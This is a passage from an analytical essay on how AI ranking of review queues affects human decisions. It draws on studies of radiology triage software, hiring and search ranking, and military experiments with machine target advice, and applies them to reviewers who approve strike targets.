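The last column shows how long a patient waits when the software misses their disease. When the radiologist is busy half the time, the miss adds about three minutes to that patient's wait. At 95%, it adds more than two hours, while flagged patients still wait only about half an hour. The benefit and the harm both depend on the length of the queue, which fits the capacity view. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, also found that triage software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed settings. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) modeled one clinic's scans for blood clots in the lung and found that adding a fourth radiologist to the three on duty nearly eliminated the time savings.

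Patients can also wait longer if they have a condition the software wasn't built to detect. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a moderately busy clinic with software that looked only for blocked arteries in the brain. At the setting that most helped patients with blocked arteries, patients with bleeding around the brain waited up to about 15 minutes longer on average. A more sensitive setting produced more false alarms, and the delay grew to about 50 minutes.

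These are averages, and individual cases can wait much longer. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, warn that when software misses a case and sorts it to the end of the list, the wait can become dangerously long. A valuable target that the software underrates would be delayed in the same way as scan 3.

### Radiologists who didn't know about the reordering, and some who did

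Early tests of triage software focused on bleeding in the brain, which can kill within hours. In *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018), software checked 347 routine head scans at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, and relabeled 94 of them "stat", or urgent. Radiologists read stat scans first and didn't know that software was changing the labels.

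The relabeled scans waited a median of 19 minutes and the others 512. These figures compare two groups of patients over the same three months, not the same kind of patient before and after, though the abstract describes the difference as a reduction from 512 to 19.

The radiologists reported bleeding in 60 of the 94 relabeled scans and found none in the other 34, so they didn't treat urgency as a diagnosis. A specialist who reread the 34 without knowing the purpose of the study found probable bleeding in four, which the first readers had overlooked even though the scans were near the top of the list. The radiologists didn't know about the software, but they worked from a list that put stat scans on top and would presumably have taken a stat label for another doctor's judgment.

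At the University of Chicago, by contrast, radiologists knew which scans the software had flagged. An alert with sample images flashed on their screens, so they could judge whether to open the scan at once. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) compared 1,829 flagged scans with 6,894 others. Flagged outpatient scans waited an average of 70 minutes, and unflagged ones 674. For inpatients, the average was 352 minutes for flagged scans and 390 for unflagged ones, and both medians were 298. Waits did not differ significantly for emergency patients, whose scans radiologists read quickly anyway.

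The Chicago radiologists confirmed about 86% of flagged scans, compared with 64% at Geisinger. Knowing about the flag may have made the Chicago radiologists more inclined to agree, but the two hospitals also used different software on different patients, and the Chicago software may have been more accurate. In both studies, the radiologists' own reports were the standard for whether the software was right, so if the flags swayed the radiologists, the software would look more accurate than it was.

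Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2023) point out in *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* that neither study measured the harm to patients whose bleeding the software missed. The software missed bleeding on 26 scans at Geisinger and 205 in Chicago.

Later evidence suggests that reordering the worklist speeds up reporting more than alerts do. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, in which software that reordered the list cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, while alerts alone cut it by 7.6%. Radiologists evidently follow the order they are given, which affects when they read a scan but not necessarily what they conclude from it.

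### The LungIMPACT trial

Testing whether order changes conclusions would require showing reviewers the same machine advice and varying only the order. The LungIMPACT trial comes close to this. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts. An AI program marked suspected abnormalities on every X-ray, and the radiologist or radiographer who wrote the report could see the marks. On randomly chosen weekdays, which accounted for 45,987 of the X-rays, the program also sent an alert to the worklist so that staff could report the suspicious X-rays first.

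The researchers then followed the patients to see whether faster reports led to faster care. The median times below are all counted from the X-ray.

| Time from X-ray to | Prioritization days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan, all patients who had one | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
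| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant, and the stage of the cancers at diagnosis didn't differ. Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH BRC in *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* that the health service "simply could not respond at the same pace". Patients still had to wait for a CT appointment, a clinic slot and a meeting of specialists. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 241 patients on prioritization days and 236 on other days had one in that time.

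The 13-hour reduction in reporting time may overstate the benefit of prioritization. Reports typically took a day or two, so X-rays from days with and without prioritization were probably waiting in the same queue. A flagged X-ray from a prioritization day could then overtake one from the day before, delaying reports in the comparison group.

Faster reading can help when the next step is ready. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a study of stroke patients with a blocked artery. AI detection was associated with alerting the stroke team 22 minutes sooner and starting the clot-removal procedure 23 minutes sooner. In an earlier trial by some of the LungIMPACT researchers, a radiographer reported each X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. By the same logic, moving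 a target to the front of the review queue would lead to an earlier strike only if aircraft and planners were available.

### Did the new order change any verdicts?

The AI and the written report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended some action for 4,994. The abstract instead gives 6,750, which equals the 4,994 plus the 1,756 X-rays with disagreements that nobody reviewed. Across all types of abnormality, the experts counted 28,133 false alarms by the AI and 5,777 findings it missed.

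The reporting staff were therefore used to overruling the software, often with good reason. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at the trial's hospitals for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. These staff saw the AI as a second pair of eyes and worried that it flagged too much. Woznitza and colleagues mention the related danger that staff who keep seeing false alarms may stop trusting the flags. Placing a case at the top of the worklist could then make a reader more skeptical.

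Doctors eventually diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients, including 53 whose X-rays the AI had flagged as abnormal but the reporting staff had read as normal. These 53 patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had marked as abnormal. The researchers know of only a few clear mistakes by the reporting staff among these 53 cases, but they haven't finished studying them.

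The trial's analysis of these disagreements combines prioritization days with other days, and only the flow chart gives a count for each. Woznitza and colleagues report several other outcomes separately for the two kinds of day, and these are closely related to the reader's verdict. If a place at the top of the list made staff more likely to see disease, more patients should have gone on to further tests on prioritization days. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, with 42,833 patients on prioritization days and 44,112 on other days.

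| Outcome | Prioritization days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray coded as needing a CT scan | 505 (1.18%) | 495 (1.12%) |
| CT scan within 14 days | 1,452 (3.4%) | 1,314 (3.0%) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 1,215 (2.8%) | 1,284 (2.9%) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 269 (0.63%) | 289 (0.66%) |

The first row records the reader's decision most directly, and it hardly differs between prioritization days and other days, although staff didn't always use the code. Referrals and cancer diagnoses were slightly less common on prioritization days, the opposite of what would be expected if readers trusted the top of the list, but neither difference was significant.

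The exception is early CT scans, which were about 14% more common on prioritization days. Chance is an unlikely explanation under a simple calculation that treats each patient as independent, but that calculation overstates the certainty because the trial randomized days rather than patients. Staff may have been more willing to recommend a scan when an X-ray was at the top of the list. But faster reports would also move some scans from the third week into the second without changing anyone's judgment.

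These figures are evidence against a large effect of order on verdicts, but they can't rule out a modest one. With so few cancers, the data are compatible with anything from 19% fewer diagnoses on prioritization days to 13% more. A cancer that the reader missed could also enter the count if another doctor found it later. And prioritization moves some X-rays up and the rest down, so if readers had become more willing to see disease at the top and less willing at the bottom, the totals might barely have changed. A sharper test would compare verdicts on the flagged X-rays alone between days with and without prioritization.

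A much larger trial changed the order without any machine ranking. In English breast screening, two experts read each woman's X-rays, and the CO-OPS trial tested whether they would detect more cancers if the second expert read each batch in reverse. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that the trial included 1,194,147 women. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that reversing the order did not change the detection rate. This result doesn't rule out fatigue in individual readers, because each still read just as many cases late in a batch. The trial also couldn't test readers' trust in a ranking, because the order carried no information about the women.

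### Twelve seconds for a normal X-ray

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists in Singapore read the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The first time, the radiologists worked in order of arrival without AI. At least four weeks later, they read the X-rays in an order set by AI, which sorted them into critical, urgent, nonurgent and normal. This time they also had to use a tool that drafted each report from the AI's findings.

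The median time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for critical X-rays and from 672 to 64 for normal ones. As the ten-scan example shows, reordering alone can't shorten the times for cases at both ends of a list. Much of the gain must have come from faster report writing or other differences between the sessions, and Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects.

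The time each X-ray stayed open is the study's most relevant result for target review. Without AI, radiologists kept critical X-rays open for a median of three minutes and normal ones for two. With AI, they kept critical X-rays open for nearly two minutes and those the AI had called normal for 12 seconds. The researchers suggest that a ready-made normal report saved time and that radiologists signed off faster when the AI agreed with them.

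Those 12 seconds may have been enough, since a normal X-ray leaves little to describe. But even when every case is read, some can get much less attention than others. If target reviewers opened every file but only glanced at the low-ranked ones, the examination rate would be 100% at every rank, counting any opened file as examined, and rank could still affect how carefully they looked. The Singapore radiologists had two reasons to hurry, because the normal X-rays were low on the list and the machine had labeled them normal, and the study can't show which mattered more.

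The radiologists deleted at least one of the AI's findings in 47% of cases and added one it had missed in 3%. The AI may have flagged too much and missed little, as the LungIMPACT program did, or the radiologists may have checked its suggestions more carefully than they searched for its omissions. Sridharan and colleagues could in principle have tested these explanations, because the same radiologists had already read the same X-rays without help. But they studied speed and did not assess whether the new arrangement changed the accuracy of the reports.

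### What a high place tells a radiologist

A place at the top of a radiology list mainly means that someone should look soon. The University of Chicago reads emergency scans first, but Ginat's software flagged only about 6% of them for bleeding. Radiologists there learn every day that an urgent scan often shows no bleeding. Reviewers of a target queue might instead learn that a high rank signals a sound target if the software usually put sound targets on top, much as Epstein and Robertson's voters adjusted to the search ranking they had practiced with. AI triage makes radiology lists somewhat more like target queues, because the scans it moves up are both urgent and more likely to show disease.

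Radiologists also normally read every scan eventually, so a low rank delays a patient's result but does not prevent it. This does not hold where low-ranked cases get no human review. A target file, by contrast, may lose its value while it waits, because the enemy may move the radar or the operation that needed it destroyed may be over.

Mistakes are also easier to find and correct in a hospital than in a target queue. A radiologist who wrongly sees a tumor usually sends the patient for a CT scan, which can show that nothing is there. Woznitza and colleagues could check readings against cancers that doctors diagnosed months later. A reviewer who wrongly approves a target may get no second test before the strike, and afterwards it may be hard to establish what the building was.

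## From choosing among items to approving each one

Radiologists judge each scan separately, as target reviewers do when they approve items one by one. But most measurements of position bias come from tasks in which people choose among competing items, where even a weak preference for the top position can have a large effect.

Suppose ten web pages answer a question equally well and 100 people each click one. A very slight preference for the top place might give the page at rank 1 40 clicks, because people have to pick a page and have no other reason to prefer one. If the same people instead judged whether each page answers the question, that preference would change a judgment only when someone was nearly undecided.

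A target reviewer also has a duty to check each file and may have to defend the decision later. The reviewer can refuse every file, whereas a searcher who refuses every result goes without an answer. All this should make rank matter less for approvals than for clicks. The difference shrinks if a commander expects a fixed number of approved targets each day, because each approval then leaves less room for the other files.

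Shortlisting falls between choosing one item and approving each one. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) had 142 online participants shortlist one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. Candidates from the bottom half of the list made up 23% of the choices when participants could pick one and 26% when they could pick three. The share was 31% for jobs whose applicants were about equally suitable and 18% for jobs whose applicants differed more, but part of that gap reflects merit, since the more suitable candidates tended to be higher on the list. Participants who could pick three still had to turn down the rest, so it is hard to infer what participants would have done if they could have accepted everyone.

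### What remains when reviewers open every file

If reviewers open every file, the chance of examination in the two-part formula for approval is 1 at every rank, so any effect of rank must come from the reviewers' verdicts.

Imagine a queue of 100 equally valid targets with equally strong files. Reviewers open every file and approve 40 of the first 50 targets (80%) and 35 of the last 50 (70%). Differences between the targets or their files can't explain the gap of 10 percentage points, and neither can reviewers skipping files. The total of 75 approvals doesn't show the gap, because reviewers who approved 75% at every rank would have reached the same total.

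Since all 100 targets are valid, every refusal is a mistake, and the reviewers made 10 mistakes in the top half and 15 in the bottom half. If all 100 were schools that the software had labeled as headquarters, the same approval rates would mean 40 wrong approvals in the top half and 35 in the bottom half. A 10-point gap in approval rates can therefore mean that reviewers were too cautious at the bottom of the list or not cautious enough at the top.

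Determining which half of the list the ranking affected would also require the reviewers' approval rate for the same files without a ranking. If that rate is 70%, they may have approved too readily near the top, and if it is 80%, they may have tired toward the end. With only 100 files, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

Rank could change a verdict in at least three ways. Reviewers may take a high rank as evidence that the target is sound, read more or less carefully depending on rank, or compare each file with the ones they have just read.

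### When rank is evidence and when it repeats the file

Reviewers who treat a high rank as evidence will approve more targets at the top of the list. This can be reasonable, because the software may have used sources that the reviewer is not cleared to see. But if the ranking rests on the same data as the target's file, a reviewer who treats the rank as further evidence counts that data twice.

Suppose a reviewer will approve a strike on a building only if they are at least 90% sure that it is a headquarters. Before opening the file, the reviewer puts the odds at 1:1. The file contains a satellite image and an informant's report, which are independent. Each is twice as likely if the building is a headquarters as if it isn't. Together they raise the odds to 4:1, or 80%, so the reviewer doesn't approve the strike.

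The reviewer then notices that the software ranked the building third. In the past, real headquarters were four times as likely as other buildings to rank that high, so the rank by itself is also 4:1 evidence that the building is a headquarters. How sure the reviewer should now be depends on what evidence the software used to rank it.

| Basis of the software's ranking | Correct odds | Correct probability |
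|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources that are not in the file | 16:1 | 94% |
| The satellite image and one new source | 8:1 | 89% |
| The satellite image and the informant's report | 4:1 | 80% |

A reviewer who treats the rank as independent evidence will arrive at 94% in all three cases and approve the strike. That is correct only in the first case. In the other two, the reviewer has counted the image twice, and in the last, has also counted the informant's report twice.

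A ranking by military value can be especially misleading here. If the software mislabels a school as a headquarters, it will give the building a headquarters' high value. The high rank then comes from the wrong label, but a reviewer may take it as confirmation that the label is right.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how much weight a person should give to AI advice in such cases. They define the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In the table, λ is 0, ½ and 1. A reviewer who knows what the ranking rests on can simply leave out the shared part. A reviewer who doesn't know the details has to discount the advice as a whole, and the correct weight is

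w = h(1 − λ) / (h − aλ²)

where h is the amount of evidence the person has and a is the amount the AI has. With no overlap, w is 1. If the AI has nothing new and the person knows more than it does, w is 0. For a person who has twice as much evidence as the AI and already knows half of what the AI knows, w is about 0.57. The formula assumes that the AI conveys exactly how strong its evidence is, which a rank does only roughly.

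Reviewers of a target queue would rarely know λ. If the same system ranks the targets and compiles their files, λ could be close to 1. In that case, a conscientious reviewer should give the rank almost no weight.

The best evidence that professionals count the same information twice comes from an experiment with 227 radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), they assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-ray, which the radiologists could also see. These estimates were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but on average, seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses. Diagnoses got better when the AI's estimates were very confident and worse when they were uncertain.

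To explain this pattern, the researchers compared several models of how the radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own reading. In the model that fit best, the radiologists made two errors: they gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading. The second error explains why the AI sometimes did harm, since underweighting good advice only reduces its benefit. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe a radiologist counting the same finding twice. It also comes from radiologists who saw a numerical score, such as 85%, and a rank might have less influence.

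Kong and colleagues point out that the two errors can partly cancel out. They analyzed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older AI models. The AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave it only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. In their model, a better AI can make people who ignore the overlap less accurate only if

λ > 1 − β/2

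where β is the fraction of the proper weight that they give the AI. At full trust, the danger starts when the person already has half of the AI's evidence. At 0.285, it starts at about 86%. Training reviewers to trust the software more could therefore backfire if the files and the ranking share most of their data.

Merely telling people that an AI was involved may not make them rely more on a list. Fabris and colleagues told half of their participants that an AI had selected the candidates from 100 applicants. These participants made 24% of their choices from the bottom half of the list, compared with 25% for the other participants.

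### More care at the top, or less

Reviewers may read the files at the top of a queue more or less closely than the rest. The effect on the approval rate depends on how many of the targets are valid. Suppose careful reading always leads to the right verdict, while a quick glance leads to approval 70% of the time, whether or not the target is valid. If 90% of the targets are valid, reading the top files carefully instead of glancing at them raises their approval rate from 70% to 90%. If only half are valid, it lowers the rate to 50%. A lower approval rate at the top could therefore mean that reviewers are judging those files correctly and approving too many invalid targets further down.

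In the earlier example, where all 100 targets were valid, the top half could have done better because reviewers read it more carefully, even if none of them trusted the ranking. The remedy would then be to read the bottom half more carefully. A supervisor who blamed trust might instead tell reviewers to be tougher on the top half and so cause more wrong refusals.

The Singapore radiologists spent much less time on X-rays that the AI had labeled normal, but the LungIMPACT trial gave little sign that reordering X-rays changed verdicts.

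*What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026) tested whether the sequence in which people do compulsory work affects its quality. Online workers filled virtual grocery orders of one, three or ten items by picking products from pictures, and had to complete every order to be paid. They saw a list of the waiting orders with each one's size and place in the queue, and new orders joined at the bottom. One experiment randomly assigned 309 workers to three groups. The first could choose the sequence, the second had to fill orders as they came in the queue, and the third had to fill the easiest first.

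In the rounds that allowed a mistake, workers who chose their own order made errors in 11.4% of jobs, and those who took jobs in order of arrival made errors in 11.1%. Workers who had to start with the easiest jobs made errors in 7.9%. The improvement came mostly from the weaker workers, and the three groups worked at about the same speed. So the order of a list can affect how well people do the work, even when they must do all of it.

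If this carried over to target review, putting the most complex targets first could cause more mistakes than starting with simple ones. But the grocery workers' mistakes were wrong products rather than wrong approvals, and their place numbers did not indicate merit. Putting simple targets first would also delay the ones the commander wants most.

Kagan's results also show that records of work can be misleading when people choose the order themselves. In an earlier experiment, workers made errors in 17.2% of the medium-sized jobs that they had moved ahead of bigger ones, and in 9.0% of those they hadn't. Most of this difference disappeared when Kagan compared each worker's jobs only with that worker's other jobs. Workers who made more errors in general were also more likely to pick easy jobs first. If target reviewers can choose which file to open next, a link between order and verdict may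 likewise reflect differences between reviewers.

### Comparison with the files just read

A mediocre file looks better after a bad one than after an excellent one. In a list sorted by merit, a file near the top has stronger neighbors than it would have further down, so comparison could make reviewers stricter at the top. This would counteract the tendency to favor top files out of trust in the ranking.

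*Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) found that the surrounding documents had a large effect on whether people judged a document relevant. People judged 42% of the test documents relevant when the surrounding documents were ones the software had rated as likely to be relevant. They judged 54% of the same test documents relevant when the surrounding documents were random or ones the software had rated as uncertain. Similarly, *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (Smucker and Jethani, 2010) found that people were more likely to judge a document relevant if the ranked list around it was poor.

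These are separate verdicts, so competition for a single choice can't explain the difference. The gap of 12 percentage points is about as large as the one in the example of 100 targets, but in the opposite direction. If reviewers judged targets this way, moving a file from rank 80 to rank 5 would lower its chance of approval. That could sometimes help, because a weak target that the software wrongly ranked near the top would stand out among strong ones. But an equally weak target near the bottom might be approved because its neighbors were worse.

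In grant decisions, the previous verdict can matter too. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2021), in *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, studied a professional services firm whose senior staff met to decide which research projects to fund. To be fair to applicants, the firm ordered the projects by criteria unrelated to quality, such as surname or application number, and didn't tell the panel which it had used. The panel was less likely to fund a project if it had just funded the previous one, and the effect was stronger later in the meeting. According to Bocconi University's *Why firms smash innovative research and development projects*, the analysis covered 763 decisions by one panel.

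Criscuolo and colleagues discuss four possible reasons. The panel may have compared each project with the last one, or fallen for the gambler's fallacy and assumed that one good project was unlikely to follow another. It may have had a rough quota in mind, or still have been learning what a typical project looked like. The quota explanation would apply to target review only if the number of approvals was limited, as it is for panels with a limited budget. The gambler's fallacy could apply to any sequence of verdicts. If most targets near the top of a queue are sound, a reviewer there will often have just approved one and may become slightly more suspicious of the next.

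Other evidence on reading order is mixed. In a hiring experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, candidates did better if the reviewer read their answers first or right after a poor candidate's. But *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reviews the literature and reports that later items most often get better ratings. It also describes assimilation, in which people notice how an item resembles the previous one and judge the two alike. In a target queue, assimilation would raise approvals among the strong files at the top. Comparison between files could therefore raise or lower approvals there, although Roegiest and Cormack's result is a reason to expect stricter verdicts.

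### Separating rank from reading order and scores

A reviewer probably opens a file ranked 5 earlier than the same file ranked 80, sees a better rank beside it, and may also see a higher score. To isolate the effect of the displayed rank, a researcher would have every reviewer open the file at the same point in the session, such as twentieth, after the same 19 others. Half the reviewers would see "rank 5" and half "rank 80", with no score. The researcher could measure the effect of reading order by hiding the rank and moving the file to a different point in the session, and the effect of the score by hiding the rank and showing different scores.

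The funding panels show an effect of reading order, since the projects had no displayed ranking. The radiologists' double counting involved a score. A hiring experiment came closer to isolating the effect of being ranked high, and it was very large.

Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, studied an online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and design. For five weeks in 2021, workers could bid for one of the top three places on an employer's list of applications. The platform randomly divided 106,788 employers into groups. One group saw the usual order, as if nobody had bid. Another saw the winning bidders at the top with no explanation, and a third saw them at the top with a "Highly Interested" label on the winning bidders' applications.

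The first group was essential, because workers who bid were better candidates. Even when their bids had no effect, their applications were twice as likely as others to lead to a job. After allowing for this, Filippas and colleagues found that a top place without a label raised an applicant's chance of an interview by 20.3% and of being hired by 32.5%. The label added about 8% to each. Most of the benefit therefore came from being at the top rather than from the information in the label. But employers probably also read the top applications first, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of displayed place from the effect of reading order.

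The two-part formula fits hiring if we treat an interview as examination and a hire as approval. Among candidates who got an interview, a top place had no detectable effect on whether the employer hired them. Between a fifth and a quarter of interviewed candidates got the job, and the estimated effect of a top place was an increase of 0.3 percentage points, plus or minus about 1.2. The Expedia data on hotel bookings showed the same pattern.

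A top place increased interviews by about 20% but hires by nearly 33%, more than expected if it had helped only by bringing interviews. Some employers may have hired people from the application alone, without a recorded interview. If so, rank may still have influenced decisions based on a short written file. Comparing only the interviewed candidates is also less reliable than the rest of the experiment, because a top place changes who gets an interview.

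These employers were also choosing among applicants rather than approving each one separately. They could refuse everyone, and before the experiment only about half of the jobs ended in a hire, but most jobs needed just one person, so hiring one applicant usually meant refusing the rest. Moving some applicants to the top did not increase the total number of hires, so those who benefited did so at the expense of others. A target reviewer who became more willing to approve the files at the top would have no such reason to refuse others, so the total number of approved targets could rise.

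## What experiments with soldiers show about machine target advice

Reviewers' trust in the software that ranked a queue partly determines whether they would favor the files at the top. Critics of military AI often assume that soldiers will defer to a machine. Recent experiments in the United States, Israel and Australia tested this assumption by giving military personnel machine advice about targets and recording their decisions.

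### Do soldiers defer to machine advice?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, the cadets judged ten aircraft, one at a time, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they answered, received a recommendation said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

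Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These people came from an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

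Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but that figure is probably far too high. If it were right, ignoring good advice would be a much more common mistake than following bad advice. The researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched answers. Their 516 cadet rounds include nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice, which should number about 524 (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × the 4/9 of rounds that came with AI advice). So cadets who were right from the start, and whose answer the AI confirmed, seem to count as having rejected its advice.

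The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. They switched about equally often for the AI and the human analyst. West Point teaches cadets about the limits of AI, and Horowitz told Defense One that such training could reduce over-reliance elsewhere, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

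The experiment doesn't fully support the headline, because nobody assigned the training at random. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the cadets also came from one country's military academy and did the task three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

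The Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to real target approval. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. Shereshevsky reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

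This is good evidence that people don't automatically give a machine's advice more weight than a person's. It is weaker evidence that reviewers check targets carefully, because someone who approved nearly everything from both sources would also show no bias toward the machine. The effect of extra detail can also be interpreted in two ways. According to the study's abstract, reproduced on Schneier on Security, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's advice, but a more detailed file may also just look more convincing.

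In the Australian study, machine advice made no detectable difference. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 12 video clips to each of 81 trainee officers. In each clip, a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier, and the trainee had to decide whether to fire a simulated gun. Shooting was correct if the stranger produced a weapon and wrong if the stranger produced a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software puts on people and objects, and the labels were wrong as often as they were right.

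In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues first showed clips to 54 trainees. They suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they showed blurred versions to another 27. The paper reports the share of correct decisions in both rounds.

| Labels | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|
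| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, but with only 27 trainees in the blurred round, the study could easily have missed a real effect of 10 percentage points. The trainees had room to improve in one series of clips, which featured an oddly shaped camera. For the clear version, with military clothing and incorrect labels, the researchers' model gave a 94% chance of a correct decision when the stranger held a rifle and a 32% chance when the stranger held the camera. Trainees did no better with correct labels than with incorrect ones in that series.

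The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The trainees could also see the stranger for themselves, whereas a target reviewer may have no independent view if the system giving the advice also supplied most of the file.

The trainees' accounts did not reliably show how the labels influenced them. With blurred video, they said that incorrect labels had harmed their decisions in 45% of cases, yet they decided correctly slightly more often with incorrect labels than with correct ones. Target reviewers' accounts of whether rank sways them might be just as unreliable.

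The three studies show that we should not assume that people will defer to machines. The West Point result also makes it plausible that training helps. But the AI was wrong about half the time at West Point and in Australia, and people may defer more to software that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use an AI that is right 80% of the time.

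### One target at a time

The experiments with West Point cadets and Australian trainees showed targets one at a time, in random order and without ranks. Neither Shereshevsky's account nor the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* mentions a ranked list. These studies therefore provide no evidence about how rank affects approvals.

The experiments also leave out two pressures that could make rank matter more. Neither group had a quota, so the cadets could have called every aircraft friendly and the trainees could have held their fire in every clip. The sessions were also short, with a median of 12 minutes for the West Point survey and about 20 minutes for the Australian session, including a questionnaire. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that their participants had no time to get tired, and some trainees complained that the clips were too slow to create a sense of urgency.

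The timing of the advice also matters. West Point cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, the precaution Talbert wants for confidence scores. In a target queue, reviewers would normally see a file's rank before reading any of it. The design of the experiment, as well as their training, may therefore have helped the cadets resist bad advice.

In the Israeli study, the source of the information affected approvals only when participants had little detail. If a displayed rank works the same way, it should influence reviewers most when the files contain little detail. This would fit the search and hotel studies, in which rank seemed to matter most when people judged from a few lines of text.

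### Distrusting the advice but following the order

Even a reviewer who distrusts the software may follow its order. The reviewer can reject a recommendation such as "this aircraft is hostile", but the order of a list mainly affects which file the reviewer opens next. Starting at the top makes sense even if the ranking is only slightly better than chance. It also makes sense for a reviewer who wants to catch the software's mistakes, because the force is likely to strike the top targets first. But if the shift ends before this reviewer finishes the list, they will have approved no targets near the bottom.

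Older naval research offers some evidence that people can distrust a machine's judgments and still let it guide their attention. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005), 27 experienced US Navy users had to watch a crowded airspace in a simulated air defense task and respond to serious threats. An algorithm continuously rated each aircraft's threat and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

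The users distrusted the algorithm and spot-checked its ratings, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they considered significant threats. Their responses to threatening aircraft were still 25% more timely than with an ordinary display. The benefit was greatest for threats toward the edges of the screen, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimmed display. The algorithm most likely changed which aircraft users looked at first, but not their judgments of which were threats.

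Radiologists responded similarly to triage software, reading flagged scans sooner but often finding nothing wrong. The naval display differed from a ranked list because it sorted aircraft into bright and dim symbols and users could still see all of them at once. A file at rank 150 is much easier to overlook than a dim symbol.

The Navy had also considered ranked lists of threats. In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995), experienced officers assessed a prototype with a "Track Priority List", which was meant to show the priority of each aircraft or ship, the reason for it and the time left to act. Rummel asked the officers which designs they preferred and how useful they found them, but didn't measure whether the ranking affected which aircraft or ships they dealt with.

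### The missing experiment

An experiment on rank would need people who review targets for a living, such as intelligence analysts and military lawyers. They would receive invented target files one at a time from what looked like a shared queue of 200. Each file would show a rank but no score. The reviewers would approve or reject each file separately and could approve as many as they wanted.

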